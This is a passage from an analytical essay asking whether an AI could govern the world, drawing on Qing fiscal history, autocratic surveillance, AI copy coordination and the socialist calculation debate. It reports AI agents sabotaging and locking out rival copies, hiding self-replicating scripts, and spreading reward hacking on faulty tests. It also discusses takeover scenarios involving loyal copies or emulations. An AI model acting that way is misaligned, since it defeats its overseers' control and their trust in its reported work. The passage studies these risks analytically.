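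To test the model, Sng used data on China's prefectures, the administrative level above the county, in 1820. Their populations and tax quotas came from an official gazetteer, and their areas and numbers of counties from digital maps. Sng measured distance from Beijing mostly along the imperial postal routes, and controlled for population density as a stand-in for how productive the land was. Prefectures farther from Beijing had lower land tax per head and fewer counties per unit of area. Both relationships were statistically significant at the 1% level, and remained so when Sng excluded every prefecture more than 2,000 kilometres from Beijing, about a third of the total. Distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, capitals under earlier dynasties, had no comparable effect, so the Qing probably did not just inherit the pattern from those dynasties.

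China's tax revenue also fell relative to its population, as the model predicts. The population grew from under 150 million in 1650 to over 400 million in 1850. In 1685, tax revenue would have fed and clothed 9.6% of the population at a basic standard. The figure fell to 5.4% in 1753 and 2.3% in 1848. Most of the decline came before the major rebellions and foreign attacks of the nineteenth century, so they can't have caused it.

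The evidence on corruption itself is weaker. According to one estimate Sng cites, an average magistrate in the early nineteenth century collected 30,000 taels of silver a year illegally, on top of a salary of 45 to 80 taels and an official supplement of 400 to 2,259. That comes to 45 million taels for all magistrates, more than the roughly 40 million in tax silver that reached the treasury each year in the 1840s. Sng acknowledges that such estimates are questionable and that only anecdotes show how corruption changed over time. Some historians instead attribute the low taxes to the Confucian ideal of benevolent rule. Sng replies that the ideal suited the emperors' interests, because officials made any tax rise fall mainly on the poor, who might then revolt.

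The Qing emperors kept the throne even after they lost revenue. Until 1850 they appointed or approved every official from the magistrate up, and no court could carry out a death sentence without their consent. They dominated China for two centuries with a thin administration, but poverty eventually left them less able to deal with rebels and foreign navies.

### Rulers who cannot promise restraint

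Ma and Rubin (2019), in *The Paradox of Power*, explain the same low taxes differently. A ruler with no legal limits can promise officials high salaries but can't be trusted to let them keep the money, because in a crisis he will be tempted to seize any wealth he can see. Officials therefore want income he can't see. The ruler asks for little tax, pays low wages, and lets officials collect extra on the side. He also benefits from keeping poor state records, because they reassure officials that their gains are safe. In Ma and Rubin's model, an absolute ruler may choose not to monitor officials even when monitoring costs nothing.

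A reform in the 1720s fits this account well. The Yongzheng emperor legalized some of the magistrates' surcharges and used the money for local government and for salary supplements called "honesty-nourishing silver". This worked for a while, but under the next emperor, higher officials began to take the money for their own needs, often when funds were short, and magistrates went back to illegal fees. Some magistrates even resisted a rise in their official pay, because hidden income was safer.

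Ma and Rubin compare annual tax revenue per person across seven states. These are the figures for 1750 to 1799:

| State | Grams of silver | Days of an unskilled worker's wages |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Ottoman Empire | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Russia | 21.0 | 8.3 |
| Spain | 63.1 | 10.0 |
| France | 66.4 | 11.4 |
| England | 158.4 | 12.6 |
| Dutch Republic | 170.7 | 22.8 |

They class the first five as absolutist and the last two as constrained. Measured in silver, the constrained states collected far more. In days' wages, which allow for differences in income, France comes close to England, so a lack of limits on the ruler can't fully explain China's 1.3 days. Land area can't either, because Russia was larger and collected six times as many days' wages as China, although most Russians lived in the European part of the country. Seven states are too few to separate the two causes, and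 both may have mattered.

The two explanations differ on whether better surveillance would help a ruler. If officials steal because the ruler can't see them, as Sng argues, better surveillance should bring in more revenue. But if they hide their income because the ruler can't credibly promise not to take it, surveillance makes that promise even harder to believe. Ma and Rubin point to China's Maritime Customs, which Western administrators reorganized in the late nineteenth century. It had published rules, good pay, secure jobs and protection from raids by the rest of the government, and it collected rapidly growing revenue with relatively little corruption. A world ruler could copy the rules and the pay, but would find it harder to copy the protection, because nobody would be strong enough to make the ruler keep its promises.

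### False reports and digital surveillance

Subordinates also control much of what a ruler knows. Sng relates that when the Yongzheng emperor made officials compete to report newly farmed land, they reported fields that did not exist, and taxpayers had to pay tax on them. Ordinary people hide their opinions too, since criticizing a dictator is risky. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), autocrats have tried to learn what the public thinks through secret opinion polls and petition systems. But they want to keep the findings secret, because people who discover that their neighbours are also angry may start to organize.

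Digital surveillance seems to offer a way round both problems, because cameras and phones send data directly to the ruler, and algorithms, unlike officials, have no careers to protect. The best-known evidence that it helps autocrats is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues. They matched records of unrest in China since the early 2010s with government contracts for facial recognition. Local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products for both government and commercial customers.

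Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, expect AI to leave autocrats worse informed. Machine learning finds patterns in data, and in an autocracy the data already reflect the government's ideology and people's fear of contradicting it. The results may therefore repeat the regime's assumptions while appearing objective. According to Crooked Timber, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related idea on 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, using a model that a Chinese social media company had used to judge political sensitivity. He concluded that machine learning does not let a government silence dissent and still learn what the public wants.

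These findings are compatible, because Beraja and his colleagues measured whether protests declined and Yang asked whether a government could understand its people. A ruler can get better at stopping protests while understanding less and less about why people want to protest. The evidence on protests is more relevant to the question of who stays in power.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI can identify people the state already suspects and filter predictable content, but they doubt that it can reliably find opponents by searching a whole population. Suppose a million people include ten real threats, and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Raising the threshold for flagging someone reduces the false alarms but misses more real opponents. They conclude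 that no amount of computing power can solve this problem.

The arithmetic is correct for a single test with a fixed error rate, but better systems can lower the rate, and a government can test people more than once. If a second, independent test is also 99% accurate, about 100 innocent people are still flagged, and after a third only one is. Independent tests are hard to design, though, because algorithms that rely on the same censored posts tend to make the same mistakes. A ruler who doesn't care about innocent people may not need the extra tests, unless the arrests provoke a revolt.

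Anastasopoulos and Lian are more persuasive about the officials who run these systems. Local governments in China have reason to hide unrest when Beijing wants stability, and to exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance. Their clearest case comes from Henan province in 2022. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a colour code, and a red code could stop them from travelling. When customers of several rural banks tried to travel to protest over their frozen savings, local officials reportedly turned their codes red. The app worked as the officials directed, and they used it to protect themselves from a local scandal.

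Iran's AI-driven cameras, installed to catch women who broke the country's dress code, did not stop the mass uprising of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded thirty thousand. Even with cameras to help find people, the government still depended on men who were willing to shoot them.

### The premise about goals

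Each of these models contains a quantity that stands for the subordinate's own interest. In the vizier example, it is the reward for joining a successful plot. If that reward is worth nothing to the able vizier, no plot is worth joining, the ruler's risk drops from 30% to 3%, and the ruler no longer has a reason to prefer a mediocre aide. In Sng's model, an official who gets no benefit from extorted money won't extort any, so the ruler can charge the full 30% in the far province as well as the near one. Officials who want the ruler to have the money don't need a promise that they can keep it. Inspectors who share the ruler's goals can still make mistakes, but they won't take bribes.

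The argument therefore holds only if the ruler's subordinates have goals of their own. Human rulers have always had to work through people with their own goals, and so would an AI that governed through human officials and soldiers. A sceptic who applies the argument to an AI that governs through machines, or through copies of itself, has to show that those would have conflicting goals too.

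## Whether many copies of one AI would act as one agent

An AI might avoid the conflicts of interest that trouble human rulers by copying itself and giving each job to a copy with the same goals. Bostrom briefly notes in *Superintelligence* that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe.

### One AI in charge of the economy

The computer engineer Wei Dai took the idea much further in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. Like Coase, Dai thinks companies stop growing when the costs of size match the benefits. The benefits include spreading fixed costs over more customers and the gains from merging monopolies in different industries.

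An invented example shows how such a merger helps. One monopolist makes engines and another puts them into cars. The number of cars sold is 100 minus the price, and neither company has any other costs. The engine maker earns the most by charging 50 per engine. The carmaker then charges 75 per car, and they sell 25 cars for a joint profit of 1,875. A merged company would charge 50, sell 50 cars and earn 2,500, so both the owners and the buyers would gain.

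Dai argues that companies don't all merge into one because the costs of coordinating people grow faster than the number of people. He attributes almost all of these costs to differences in what people want. Firms pay for monitoring and audits, and lose good deals because one side hides what it knows. If every worker were an AGI that wanted what the chief executive wants, these costs would vanish. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not control everything. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* also forecasts that some countries might put all their productive resources under one AGI to outcompete the rest.

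Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the economic argument compelling for human-level AGI but doubted that companies would get that far without a government's agreement, since laws already limit their power. Dai replied that competition between countries would push governments to agree, just as the apparent success of Soviet planning once won Western support for socialism. But he admitted that this episode was also "a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future".

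Separate AIs might also become one agent. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two corporations that want to do the same. Trading requires bargaining and enforceable contracts. Merging avoids some of that but gives a human company more employees to supervise, a problem that AIs might not have. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he suggests that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that would guide their choices.

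In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes how a company of AI copies might work. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, can't oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and absorb what they learned, either from their summaries or through direct changes to its network. Patel expects this to end almost all miscommunication, which goes beyond Dai's claim about shared goals.

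Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and he doesn't think one firm would inevitably absorb the economy. A very large firm could lose touch with the market, and its shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AIs that ran it. The shareholders' ignorance would not limit an AI that had no owners.

### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied similar reasoning to emulations, programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. Copies of one emulation start with the same loyalties, but different experiences could make those loyalties diverge. Shulman's remedy is to test a copy thoroughly, save it, run duplicates briefly, then delete them and start fresh ones from the saved version. He calls a group of emulations a superorganism if its members accept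 deletion for the sake of shared aims. Such a group could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of copies, perhaps one for every other resident.

Such a ruler would not have Hume's problem of persuading the guards. It might also take greater risks in war. Losing 90% of the population to retaliation would be a catastrophe for ordinary individuals, but a superorganism could restore its losses from saved copies once it had captured enough hardware.

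If copies were replaced regularly, however, each new one would, like a newly transferred Qing magistrate, know little about the place it had to govern. The departing copy could leave notes, but along with useful experience these could pass on whatever had begun to change its loyalties.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the benefits of unity on this scale would outweigh its drawbacks. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observes that successful species and organizations often enforce shared values in small units, such as a team, but much less in a nation or the world. The parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and their values may change as they do. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist, and what the specialists have learned may be hard to merge. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most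 of the gains Shulman describes. Dai accepts that emulations face a trade-off between shared values and specialized skill, but thinks that copies of an AGI could probably specialize without changing their values.

Hanson also questions whether shared values would achieve as much as Shulman and Dai expect, because "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson (2023) lists what a sudden takeover by one AI would require, including great skill at managing its "now-enormous internal coordination problems". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers that a superintelligence's powers would far outweigh the difficulty of coordinating itself. The essay gives no further argument for this, and the difficulty would grow with the powers, since an AI that runs a billion copies has more to coordinate than one that runs a thousand.

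Dai asked Hanson what else causes poor coordination and got no answer. Shah suggested a cause from his own experience of large companies. He had wanted what the company wanted, but its plan was too big and complex for him to understand. Dai replied, using an idea of Hanson's, that each division could run like a separate company while a chief executive looked for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions, so nobody would need to understand the whole plan.

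Many copies of one AI would resemble the firms in Williamson's puzzle, in which a large firm buys up small ones. Copies that shared the owner's goals would not need bonuses, though an overconfident head office might still interfere with their work. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest cause larger losses than the other problems, but Dai remained somewhat unsure because of a remark by Hanson.

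Coordination failures without any conflict of interest are easy to find. *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, a LessWrong post by johnswentworth, describes a car dealership whose sales staff don't know which cars the marketing department is advertising. The two groups sit apart and rarely talk, and even if they did talk, someone would have to put the information into a form that the sales staff could use.

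### Same goals, same information, same commands

Copies of one AI could be united by having the same goals, knowing the same things, or following the same commands. Being united in one of these ways doesn't guarantee being united in another. Conscripts follow the same commands without wanting the same things, and the staff of a car dealership all want to sell cars but don't all know the same facts.

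| What the copies share | Costs this removes | Costs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Bribery, shirking, deliberate concealment, and the inspectors needed to prevent them | Honest mistakes, duplicated work, clashing plans |
| Information | Ignorance at the top, misunderstandings, disputes about facts | Conflicts over goals, and the work of sending and reading everything |
| Commands | Duplicated work and clashing plans | Disobedience if goals differ, and bad orders if the commander knows too little |

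Dai's argument is mainly about goals. Shared goals would reduce Williamson's control loss but not eliminate it, since honest misunderstandings would remain.

Shared information is harder to maintain than shared goals. Two copies know the same things at the moment of copying, but their knowledge begins to differ as soon as they do different work. If every copy sends a daily report to every other copy, a thousand copies send 999,000 reports a day, and a million copies send about a trillion. The number of reports grows with the square of the number of copies, and the sceptic's argument depends on this kind of growth. Patel's central AI would avoid it, because a million copies would send only a million reports to the centre and get back an updated model. But the centre would have to read a million reports a day, or rely on summaries that might leave out something important.

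### Copies with different evidence

Suppose two copies want to shut down a rival project, which is equally likely to be at a northern or a southern site. They succeed only if both go to the right site. Each has a separate report about the location that is correct 80% of the time. If each acts on its own report, both go to the right site 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, which is the best they can do without communicating. They therefore fail 36% of the time, even though they have the same goal and reason perfectly.

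If one copy obeys the other, they succeed 80% of the time. Exchanging reports does not improve this, because when the two reports conflict the copies can only guess, and they need a rule to make sure they guess alike. If a third copy also has its own report and must also go to the right site, they succeed more often by sharing reports than by obeying one copy.

| | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
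| Each acts on its own report | 64% | 51% |
| All obey one copy, which has only its own report | 80% | 80% |
| All share their reports and follow the majority, with a fixed rule for ties | 80% | 90% |

Hanson is therefore right that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. But messages or orders solve most of the problem, and software can send both easily as long as the copies can reach each other. The copies also have to trust what they receive, and an opponent might have altered the sender without changing how its messages look. Dai assumes that copies can simply ask each other for honest answers. To do so safely, they would need a way to check that the other copy was still faithful, which brings back some of the burden of monitoring.

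### Copies with tasks of their own

If a program's goal is "finish my task", copying it produces two agents whose goals have the same wording but refer to different tasks. The problem is especially serious for an AI that wants to rule. If it wants *itself* to be in charge, and not just any faithful copy, then every copy it makes competes with it for power.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test of copies with conflicting tasks. According to a Chinese account, 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. Only one version could be used, and nobody had told the copies about each other. When their work kept disappearing, they assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them. They wrote scripts to find and stop each other's programs,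 then scripts that copied themselves under harmless-looking names. In some runs, copies locked their rivals out of the machine.

Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, in which the copies removed their hostile code, left written apologies and asked humans to step in.

Identical software was not enough to make these copies one agent. They fought partly because none of them knew at first that the others existed, but their tasks would have conflicted anyway. The truces also depended on humans who could decide which version should win. In a world run by copies, one copy would need the authority to settle such disputes.

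An AI could avoid the problem by giving every copy a goal that means the same thing whichever copy has it, such as "the owner gets a working program". Shulman argues that it would want to, because if A makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both, A usually does best if B and C care equally about each other. Dividing up the work is harder, because a copy in charge of one district has to attend to it without putting that district's interests above everyone else's, which human departments often fail to do.

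*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found related problems in more ordinary work. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated situations where several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget.

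### Large teams with one goal

Agents can do much better when they work on the same project. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. One agent led the other 999. They had a list of 60 statements to prove, 47 lemmas from an earlier version of the proof, and a shared database for claiming tasks and posting notes. They finished in 28.7 hours with no human directing them. The earlier version had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days.

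That team therefore had a common goal, a common record and a single leader. The goal alone would probably not have been enough, because in the first attempts at the earlier version, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The researchers solved this by moving the work to a platform that showed which pieces still needed proof. So Hanson's "other factors" held back a team with one goal, but a better shared record was enough to overcome them.

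Mathematical proof suits large teams unusually well. It divides into pieces, and a computer checks every step, so no agent has to trust another's work. An emperor has no comparable way to check a report that a distant province is peaceful.

*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), another Chinese account of Anthropic's study, reports that 45 agents running the model Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and discussed their findings on a forum. The group found 266 flaws, while agents that searched separately found 21. But the group also wrote about four times as much text and searched far more of the code, and within the same directories the two methods cost about the same per flaw. In another test, each agent had only part of the information needed to choose the best option. Most groups combined the information poorly, and even the best groups were right only about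 85% of the time, less often than a single agent that had all the information.

### How cheating spreads between copies

What an agent sees can also change whether it follows its instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, but the rules forbade writing code just to pass the test.

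When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' work. 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheat in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

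One result supports Shulman's plan to replace copies before their loyalties drift. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. Handing the work to a fresh agent with only the previous agent's notes removed most of the effect, lowering the rate to 39%.

Not all models have this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results don't show how often such behaviour would start or spread in other work.

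Using one model for every job makes any weakness in it more dangerous. As 新智元 points out, if one copy makes a mistake, the others will probably make it too. A Roman emperor's guards had different characters and interests, so a plotter might win over some and be betrayed by others. But an argument or trick that turned one copy of an AI against its ruler might turn them all.

### From present models to superintelligence

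Copies of the same model fought each other in these experiments, which is enough to refute the idea that copies must act as one agent. The experiments don't show that copies of a superintelligence would fight. The failures varied widely between models, and simple measures such as a database, a leader or a few warnings reduced several of them. A superintelligence could set up these measures itself.

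It would be just as rash to infer from the Fermat project that an AI could coordinate a world government. A thousand agents worked for a little over a day on machines the company controlled, and nobody was trying to subvert them. Governing the world could take billions of copies working for decades, against opponents who would try to mislead or corrupt them.

The argument from scale depends most on how fast the work of coordination grows with the number of copies, and there is little evidence on this. Paliskara and colleagues saw some models stall as teams got larger, and Anthropic found that adding agents did not automatically speed up work whose parts depended on one another. Better records should reduce the delays if they arise because agents don't know what the others are doing. But if too many decisions have to wait for other decisions, a more capable AI could face the same problem on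 a large enough job.

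## Why a central planner lacks the knowledge to run an economy

An AI whose copies worked together perfectly would still have to decide what they should make and how. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central authority could make such decisions well for an entire economy. They call this the socialist calculation debate because it began as an argument about states that own all the factories, mines and land. The debate is about administering an economy, and an agent that only wanted to dominate the world could leave most of that to other people.

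### Mises on choosing without prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state can't add up what a project costs. The state owns all the capital goods, the materials and machines used to make other things, so nobody buys or sells them and they have no prices. Mises accepted that the state could still find out what consumers wanted. If people traded their rations at one cigar for five cigarettes, for example, the state could see this and adjust.

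One of his examples is a new railway. Suppose, with invented figures, that one route needs 1,000 tonnes of steel and 200,000 hours of labour, while another needs 600 tonnes and 300,000 hours. The second route is cheaper only if a tonne of steel is worth more than 250 hours of labour. Whether it is depends on what everyone else could do with the steel and labour, which the planners can't learn by counting tonnes and hours.

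Some socialists proposed to measure every cost in hours of labour. Mises replied with an example of two products that each take ten hours to make, including one hour to produce each unit of raw material. The first uses two units of the material and the second uses one. Measured in hours, they cost the same, but if the material is scarce, the first uses up more of something valuable.

Mises accepted that a planner could run an economy in which nothing ever changes, since it could keep doing what a market had done before. He also noted that state-owned enterprises in a market economy can calculate because they can use market prices. A world ruler who abolished markets everywhere would have no outside prices to use.

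His conclusion that useful prices require private owners was too strong. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, notes that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich later treated production planning as an optimization problem, in which planners try to achieve the most with limited resources. Solving it gives each resource a number that reflects its scarcity, and planners can use these numbers as prices. But they first need accurate data about the resources and the possible methods of production.

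### Lange's planning board

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to find prices without private owners or much mathematics. A planning board announces a price for every input. The managers of state enterprises choose the cheapest way to produce at those prices, and expand until making one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The board raises the price of steel if managers ask for more than there is, and lowers it if some is left over.

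Lange was answering the objection that a planner would have too many equations to solve. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had calculated that finding the right prices for 100 people and 700 goods would require solving 70,699 equations, and had concluded that the only practical way to solve them was to watch the market. Lange's board would copy the market's method, so it would not need to solve the equations directly.

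The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that a central planning board could judge its managers. In essays collected in *Individualism and Economic Order*, he asks how the board would tell whether a manager who had lost money was foolish or unlucky. Managers who can be fired for losses will avoid even risks worth taking. If one manager promises to get more out of a machine than another does, the board has to decide whether to believe the promise. Under capitalism, people who have made and kept money decide how much of it to risk. Hayek expected the board to end up directing all new investment itself.

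Hayek attributed the difficulties of central planning "only" to the imperfections of the human mind. He saw no way to overcome them, but he did not call central planning impossible. Someone who expects a superintelligence to have a much better mind could therefore accept everything Hayek says about human planners and still think it could plan an economy.

According to Kowalik's *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (1987), Lange promised to reply in the autumn of 1940 but took about a quarter of a century. In 1945 he declined to revise his original study because his views had changed too much. Kowalik suggests that he had come to favour a mixed economy with a working market. In his reply, *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic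 computing device that was prone to business cycles. He conceded that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer. But he assumed that someone would have the numbers to put into the equations.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) described what is now called the knowledge problem: no single mind ever has the data for a whole society, because they exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge in many people's heads. Experts can gather scientific knowledge, but much of what matters is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which cargo ships are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Official statistics lose such facts because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the information may be out of date by the time a report arrives.

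Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. Hayek's example is a shortage of tin. Suppose five firms each use ten tonnes of tin a month, and each knows only its own cost of switching to a substitute.

| Firm | Extra cost of replacing one tonne of tin |
|---|---|
| Toy maker | 10 |
| Roofer | 20 |
| Bearing maker | 40 |
| Solder maker | 70 |
| Cannery | 90 |

Suppose five firms use tin, and a flooded mine cuts their supply from 50 tonnes to 30. When the price reaches 30 a tonne, a toy maker and a roofer switch to substitutes, at a total cost of 300. The other three keep buying tin because replacing it would cost them more. A planner who did not know the firms' costs might cut each firm's supply by four tonnes, which would cost 920. The price leads the firms to the cheapest solution even though none of them knows the others' costs or has heard about the flood.

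Lange's board could reach it too. If the board announces a price of 5, the firms ask for 50 tonnes. At 15 they ask for 40, and at 25 they ask for 30, so the board stops there. It never learns that the cannery would have paid up to 90. The example therefore supports using prices, whether shareholders or the state own the firms. Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the data would use something like prices, because otherwise it would have to reconsider the whole economy after every small change.

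### Four claims about planning

People who cite the knowledge problem may mean any of four things:

1. The planner has too much to compute.
2. People have too much to tell the planner.
3. People know things that they can't put into words or data.
4. Some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people act.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) similarly distinguishes three features of knowledge in Hayek's account: it is dispersed, often tacit, and quick to change. An answer to one of the four claims may not answer the others. Lange's computer, for instance, answers only the first.

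### Computing a plan

The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and consistent plan for the coming year. Yuri Maltsev, a former economist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, recalls the joke in a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay.

The basic calculation is simple. Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, that mining a tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel, and that consumers want 95 tonnes of steel. If *x* is the output of steel and *y* the output of coal, then

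x = 95 + 0.1y and y = 0.5x,

so the economy must make 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. The economist Wassily Leontief extended this method, called input–output analysis, to any number of goods. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, found that ordinary computers could easily plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 consumer goods.

Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argue that such advances make a planned economy workable. In *Information and Economics* (1997), they accuse Hayek of treating information as something in people's minds and ignoring the technology that records it. Prices themselves depend on coins, ledgers and other aids to counting. In their scheme, planners infer what people want from how fast each product sells, leave matters such as the level of health care to democratic votes, and calculate what industry has to produce.

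Cockshott and Cottrell are right that computing power is no longer the main obstacle. But someone still has to supply the table of inputs, and the simple form of the calculation assumes one known method of making each good, so it can't choose between two railway routes. That choice requires an optimization like Kantorovich's and more data. They also base prices on hours of labour, so they must answer Mises's point about scarce materials, and they say little about why people would report honestly or work well. Samothrakis, who also favours planning, considers the argument about planners' knowledge "still very valid", though less so for food, shelter and other basic goods whose consumption changes slowly.

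### Why one round of reports is not enough

*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) formalizes the claim that people have too much to tell the planner, using a model with *n* buyers and *n* goods. Each buyer wants one item and has a private list of acceptable ones. The aim is to give as many buyers as possible an item on their list.

First suppose that every buyer sends the planner one message of *l* bits, all at the same time, and the planner then assigns the goods. If nobody makes random choices, the best possible result can exceed the planner's by a factor of at least

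n / (8l + 4 log n),

with logarithms to base 2. Take *n* = 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, so that log *n* is 30. Thirty bits are enough to name one item. With messages of that length, the factor is about three million. In the kind of case that the proof constructs, the planner satisfies at most 90 buyers when it could have satisfied 268 million.

The planner does so badly because buyers don't know which items on their lists other people want, so they can't tell which ones are worth reporting. If each buyer names a random item from their list, the factor falls to roughly the square root of *n*, or about 33,000.

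An auction gives buyers the information they lack. Every item starts at a price of zero. In each round, each buyer without an item names one at random from the cheapest on their list. Each named item goes to one of the buyers who named it, its price rises by a small step *δ*, and any previous holder loses it and has to choose again. Buyers stop bidding for an item when its price reaches 1. After a number of rounds proportional to log *n*/*δ*², the result is within a factor of about 1 + *δ* of the best possible.

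The proof shows that, on average, the auction needs at most 4 log *n*/*δ*² rounds to satisfy at least a fraction 1 − 2*δ* of the largest possible number of buyers. With a billion buyers and *δ* = 0.1, that means at most 12,000 rounds to reach 80%. No buyer sends more than 360,000 bits in that time, about as much as a small photograph. If each buyer instead sent 360,000 bits all at once, a planner who made no random choices could not guarantee satisfying even 0.3% of the largest possible number. Doubling the size of the market raises the limit on the auction's rounds by only 400.

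A planner with enough storage could ask for everyone's full list. For a billion buyers, the lists would take up about 144 million gigabytes, which is a lot but feasible. Collecting full lists becomes impossible when people care about combinations of goods, because 100 goods can form about 10^30 combinations. For a broad class of such preferences, Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no single round of messages can guarantee a result close to the best unless the messages are exponentially long. Many rounds of messages of manageable length can get within a factor of two of the best result.

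They present these theorems as support for Hayek, but the theorems support interaction rather than private ownership. A footnote excludes planners like Lange's board, because a planner who keeps announcing prices and listening to the replies can do whatever a market does with information. The theorems therefore count against a ruler who collects reports once and then issues orders, but not against one who keeps asking questions. That ruler may still need thousands of exchanges with everyone concerned, and has to finish before the answers go out of date.

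### What people can't report

Tacit knowledge is knowledge people use but cannot easily put into words or data. A baker may know by feel when dough is ready without being able to explain how. Most of Hayek's 1945 examples aren't tacit, since a shipper can easily say that a ship is half empty.

Even markets leave tacit knowledge with the baker and pass on only its results, such as how much bread the bakery offers and at what price. A planner can do the same by letting the baker decide how to make the dough. So unless machines can learn such skills by observation, tacit knowledge is a reason for a ruler to delegate, but it does not by itself limit how many bakers one ruler can govern.

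A planner has more trouble with knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can be sure that customers will like a new product until someone offers it to them. Lange himself observed that the television industry created the demand for television sets. He argued from this that the state should plan long-term investment, because planners can learn little about such changes from present prices. Cockshott and Cottrell also deny that preferences meaningfully exist before people buy things. They conclude that the planner can watch sales instead of collecting preferences, which is reasonable for goods already on the shelves.

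Developing new goods takes experiments that mostly fail, and someone has to pay for them. A central planner could fund them, even several rival ones at once, but it would have to decide which managers to trust with the money, a problem Hayek raised. It would also tend to overlook ideas it thought unpromising, whereas in a market, an inventor whom one investor turns down can try another.

Simulations can easily leave out this kind of discovery. Fernández Salguero compared a computerized planner with a simulated market in ten hypothetical economies, scoring each on shortages, inequality, pollution and other harms. The planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31, where lower is better. But only the planner used the table of which industries supply which, and in a typical run about 41% of industries had no firm. Neither the planner nor the firms could invent anything. Fernández Salguero concludes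 that the experiment does not show planning to be superior.

### A formal version of Austrian economics

Mises believed that economics follows from the mere fact that people act with a purpose. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) put the foundations of his theory into formal logic. They prove that choosing one thing means giving up another, that time is scarce, and that each additional unit of a good serves a less urgent purpose. The last proof needs five extra assumptions that Mises left implicit. They also used the proof checker Lean to confirm that their basic axioms don't contradict one another.

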